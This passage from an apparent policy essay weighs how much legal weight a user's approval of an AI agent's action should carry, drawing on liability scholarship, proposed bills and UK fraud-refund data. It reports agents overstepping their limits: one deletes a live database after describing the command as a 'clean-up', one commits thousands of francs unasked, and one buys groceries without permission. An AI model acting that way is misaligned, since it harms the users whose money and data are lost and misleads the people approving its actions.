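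The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). A developer might argue that an action was intended if a user approved it after reading an accurate prompt. The developer could not make that argument about an action that no user approved, which is the situation alleged in a 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over hacking by its agents.

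## How much weight should the law give a human approval?

The developer clicked yes, and her company lost $100,000. Some people think that click should decide the case against her, and others would use it to divide the loss. Others would count the click only if she understood what she was approving. A fourth group would put the loss on whoever could best have prevented it or insured against it, whether or not she clicked yes. Few writers hold any of these positions without qualification, and some apply different ones to different disputes.

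### Holding people to what they approve

One argument for treating an approval as decisive is that the developer chose the agent, the command was on her screen, and she could have refused. Another is that other people need to rely on what a person visibly does. A shop that ships an order cannot know whether the buyer read the screen. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Philipp* when it held that a bank must carry out its customer's clear instruction.

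In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that if an AI agent makes a contract for someone, that person cannot object that they did not know what the agent was doing.

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would go further for licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that the bill would make them fully responsible for advice and decisions based on AI. The developer would be immune from liability for the AI's errors if it published details of the system's limits and failures and did not act recklessly or fraudulently.

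The shop has a good argument for relying on the user's outward acts, because those are all it can see. The vendor has a poor basis for the same argument, since it supplied the software that wrote the prompt. A court could hold a user to an order she approved and still let her recover the cost from a vendor whose prompt misdescribed it.

### Blaming the nearest human

The choice argument also assumes that the person who approved the action had real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often overestimate that control after an accident. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

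One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the instrument operators relied on led them to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error". The operators had made a mistake, but the plant's designers and managers had given them the wrong information.

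The developer who read "clean-up" was in a similar position, except that she was also shown the literal command. Elish gives another example that is even closer to an approval prompt. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver approved by using the turn signal. The driver would remain responsible even though the car was doing the driving.

Elish acknowledges that operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. She also limits her argument to public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But perceptions can affect who sues, because people who think an accident was their own fault may never find out whether they have a claim. Grigorev,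 for example, blamed himself for the deletion of his course platform.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, offer a test for when blaming the human is fair. A person may legitimately be responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise she may be only a "liability sponge", there to take the blame. The developer had the power to refuse and the training to judge a command. She probably had time, unless her employer's deadlines left her none. But the description, at least, did not give her accurate information.

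They also point out that regulators often add a human to an automated system without deciding what job that person should do. Some humans are there to catch errors, some to take responsibility, and some only to slow things down. An approval prompt that gives a user ten seconds to stop a runaway agent may be worth having even if nobody could evaluate the command in that time. But it would be a mistake to treat her silence or her click as proof that she had checked the command.

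### Dividing the loss

Most American states and the UK panel on AI liability would treat a careless approval as a reason to reduce damages. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives one of the more detailed versions of this approach for agents. Yao would have courts use the agent's log to find the step that caused the harm. They would then ask what goal the user had set, whether the step was a means to that goal, whether the step fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent should have stopped to ask.

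In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure commitment. The agent's developer or supplier may therefore be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent make payments without restriction, he would bear some of the loss.

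Yao would not treat switching off the prompts as a waiver of all the user's rights. An "informed, specific, and risk-proportional waiver" could count against the user, but a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" would not cover a defamatory post. If the vendor controlled the logs and they are missing or incomplete, a court could infer that the missing records would have hurt the vendor's case. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against real rulings, and that users may get used to approving actions without checking them.

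Schemes that divide responsibility can easily leave the hardest question, who pays, unresolved. Another proposal, *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), considers an agent that mishears a request to phone someone. It labels the agent the "Driver", with the largest share of responsibility, and the user the "Approver", who shares the consequences because he did not catch the mistake. The company that made the agent is only a "Contributor". The agent cannot pay the Driver's share, so the user and the company would still have to dispute who owes it.

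Fault percentages are also hard to predict. Amy Stein, a law professor, describes an electrician who put his ladder too close to a robot running in test mode and refused to move it when workers warned him. The robot hit the ladder and he fell. The jury found him only 2 per cent at fault and awarded more than $3.5 million, apparently because the supervisor on duty knew almost nothing about robots. In another case she cites, a worker who bypassed safety precautions to fix a machine with a robotic arm recovered nothing, because the court held that he had assumed the risk.

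Haykel counts five American jurisdictions (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia) where a claimant who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. He gives the example of a Washington Post reporter who logged an OpenAI agent into his grocery account, where it spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission. If a Virginia court considered it slightly careless to log the agent in, the reporter would lose a negligence claim entirely, even though OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before buying anything.

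### Borrowing informed consent from medicine

Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), would keep assumption of risk as a defence but change what it requires. She sees a conflict between its two main elements, voluntary choice and knowledge of the risk. Early users of AI are usually eager, so their choice is voluntary, but few of them understand the technology well enough to know its risks. Depending on how broadly courts interpret the defence, it could defeat most claims or protect almost no defendants.

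Her solution draws on the law of informed consent, under which a doctor must tell patients about a treatment's risks and reasonable alternatives. She proposes stronger disclosure by companies that want to rely on the defence. Under her proposal, courts would still ask what a user with specialised knowledge or experience actually understood, but for everyone else they would ask what a reasonable person would have understood.

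To meet a medical standard, an approval prompt would have to state what the command does, how bad the result could be, whether anyone can undo it, and what else would achieve the same goal. The developer's prompt might read: "This deletes the live orders database. There is no backup. Deleting old log files would free about as much space." She could easily understand that. Patients who sue usually also have to show that a reasonable person would have refused if properly informed. She could show that too, since hardly anyone would wipe a live database to free some storage.

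Getting the software to produce those sentences is difficult. A surgeon knows which operation she is proposing, but the developer's agent may have been wrong about what its action would do. If a model has mistaken a live database for unused resources, it will accurately describe the risks of deleting unused resources but omit the risks of deleting the database. A reliable disclosure would need a separate check, such as conventional code that looks up when someone last used the database and whether a backup exists.

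The number of prompts is also a problem, because people rarely have surgery but a developer might answer 100 prompts in a day. At 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their clearest prompt, that would take 55 minutes. Informed consent is therefore realistic only for a few dangerous actions. Yao's list is a reasonable start: actions that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant money or have legal consequences.

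A patient can also usually tell what she has consented to and when it is over. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may pass the user's data or part of the task to another agent, which may carry on even if the user then withdraws consent.

Stein's test of knowledge could produce odd results. Because the developer has relevant expertise, her case would depend on what she actually understood, and she thought she was approving a clean-up. The householder who paid the forged invoice has no such expertise, so a court would ask what a reasonable person would have understood. If it decided that most people know about invoice fraud, he could lose his whole claim over a danger he had not thought of. Stein wants to give users a reason to learn about the technology, and she has a point that a purely subjective test rewards ignorance. But comparative fault already uses an objective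 standard, and it would only reduce his damages.

### Making the party best placed to prevent the loss pay

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. Haykel argues that this is often the AI developer, which controls the system's design, training and safeguards. He suggests that legislatures could help injured people by presuming the developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices. The developer could then escape liability by proving that it followed the applicable standards or, where none existed, used reasonable safeguards.

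Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* would likewise move liability from the people who supervise AI to the people who build it. It identifies contractual limits on liability as one thing that separates AI companies from the harm their products cause.

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions of the human kind, which could let the companies behind them escape liability. They propose judging the program's conduct by objective standards such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies responsible for it to those standards. Using an AI agent in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a human contractor had told the developer that he was about to clear out some unused resources, and had wiped the live database after she said "fine", few people would think her answer excused him.

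*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would sometimes treat an AI's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule. If a court treated a deletion as deliberate, the developer's company could sue for conversion, but the vendor could then plead her approval as consent, which is a complete defence. She would have to answer that the false description made her consent ineffective.

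The main objection to placing all liability on vendors is that the user is sometimes the least-cost avoider. The developer's company knows which database is live and how valuable it is, and can keep backups or buy insurance. The householder could have phoned his builder to check the new account number. A vendor that charges everyone $200 a month cannot easily tell a hobbyist's test data from a hospital's records. If it had to cover every loss, careful customers would pay higher prices to subsidise careless ones.

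*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making the agent's provider responsible if the agent exceeded its authority, ignored a withdrawn permission or failed to keep the required logs. The account holder would be responsible for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". The word "knowingly" would exclude most people who click without reading.

Writing about defamation in 2024, Ayres and Balkin said that users should also take reasonable steps to verify what a language model produces, but that this might change once models became reliable enough to trust. The same reasoning applies to approvals. As agents make fewer mistakes, it becomes more reasonable to approve an action without checking it. But the vendor of a very reliable agent may not have been careless either, and a rule based on fault would then leave the victim of a rare disaster to bear the loss. That is a better argument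 for strict liability or insurance than the claim that vendors are usually to blame.

### What each rule rewards

If an approval shifted the whole loss to the user, vendors would gain by asking for approval as often as possible. Each extra prompt would cost them almost nothing and protect them a little more, even as users paid less attention. If an approval shifted none of the loss, users would have less reason to read the prompts and vendors would have less reason to show them. Vendors would still want to ask whenever a person's answer was likely to save them money.

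Suppose a type of command causes a $100,000 loss once in every 10,000 uses, an expected loss of $10 per use. The user can read the command carefully, which takes $3 worth of her time and catches half the mistakes. Or the vendor can keep deleted data recoverable, which costs it $1 and prevents 90% of the loss.

| Who pays for the loss | What they do | Cost of precautions | Expected loss left | Total |
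|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, because she approved | She reads carefully, and the vendor only asks | $3 | $5 | $8 |
| The vendor, whatever she clicked | The vendor keeps data recoverable, and she does not read | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| The vendor if it was careless, otherwise the user | The vendor keeps data recoverable, and she does not read | $1 | $1 | $2 |

Putting the loss on the vendor works well here because the vendor's safeguard is cheap. If the safeguard cost $12, the vendor would rather pay for the $10 loss, and the user would still have no reason to read, so the total cost would be $10. A rule based on fault would then do better, because omitting a $12 precaution against a $10 loss is not careless. The user would bear the loss, so she would read, and the total cost would be $8.

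A fault rule therefore gives the best result in both cases, but only if courts can estimate these figures and the vendor expects to pay. Liability caps undermine the second condition. If the most a vendor can owe is $2,400, its expected liability is 24 cents per command, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 on a safeguard. Customers could choose vendors with better safeguards, but most have no way to compare them.

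### Did refunds make bank customers careless?

Britain requires banks to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, which is close to compensating people regardless of what they approved. Before the requirement took effect, some banks warned that it would make customers less careful, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Economists call taking less care when someone else bears the loss moral hazard.

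The evidence so far does not support the warning. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Frontier Economics wrote for the Payment Systems Regulator, found that the refund rule was a significant reason, though not the only one, why banks did more to stop fraud. Frontier Economics reports that losses sent over Faster Payments fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The number of scams fell by about 35,000, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The biggest falls were at the firms that had had the most fraud, as one would expect if the threat of paying refunds had pushed them to act.

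The regulator's own update, PSR (2026), found no indication that people had become significantly less cautious, although banks had returned 88 per cent of the money lost in cases covered by the scheme. Claims rose for the first 13 months before levelling off, which could reflect carelessness, but also that refunds give victims a reason to report. The PSR explains that the figures count claims when banks close them and leave out payments made before the scheme began, so some early growth was inevitable. In a separate survey of more than 1,500 adults, victims who had received refunds said they felt more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, though this is weaker evidence than careful behaviour would be.

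These results are encouraging for people who want vendors to bear more of the loss, but bank transfers differ from agents' prompts. People make far fewer transfers, and they save little time by not checking them. A developer who stops reading prompts saves time every day, so a promise of compensation might do more to make her careless. On the other hand, a company that loses its database also loses customers and puts its staff under stress, and a refund wouldn't fully make up for that.

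The British scheme's deduction of up to £100 and its exception for gross negligence also give customers some reason to be careful. However, Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that outcomes remain inconsistent, partly because of the scheme's limits and exceptions, and Which? adds that similar claims can succeed at one bank and fail at another. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026. A vendor that promised to cover its agent's mistakes could copy the fixed deduction, which gives users a small reason to read what they approve without requiring anyone to decide how careless they were.
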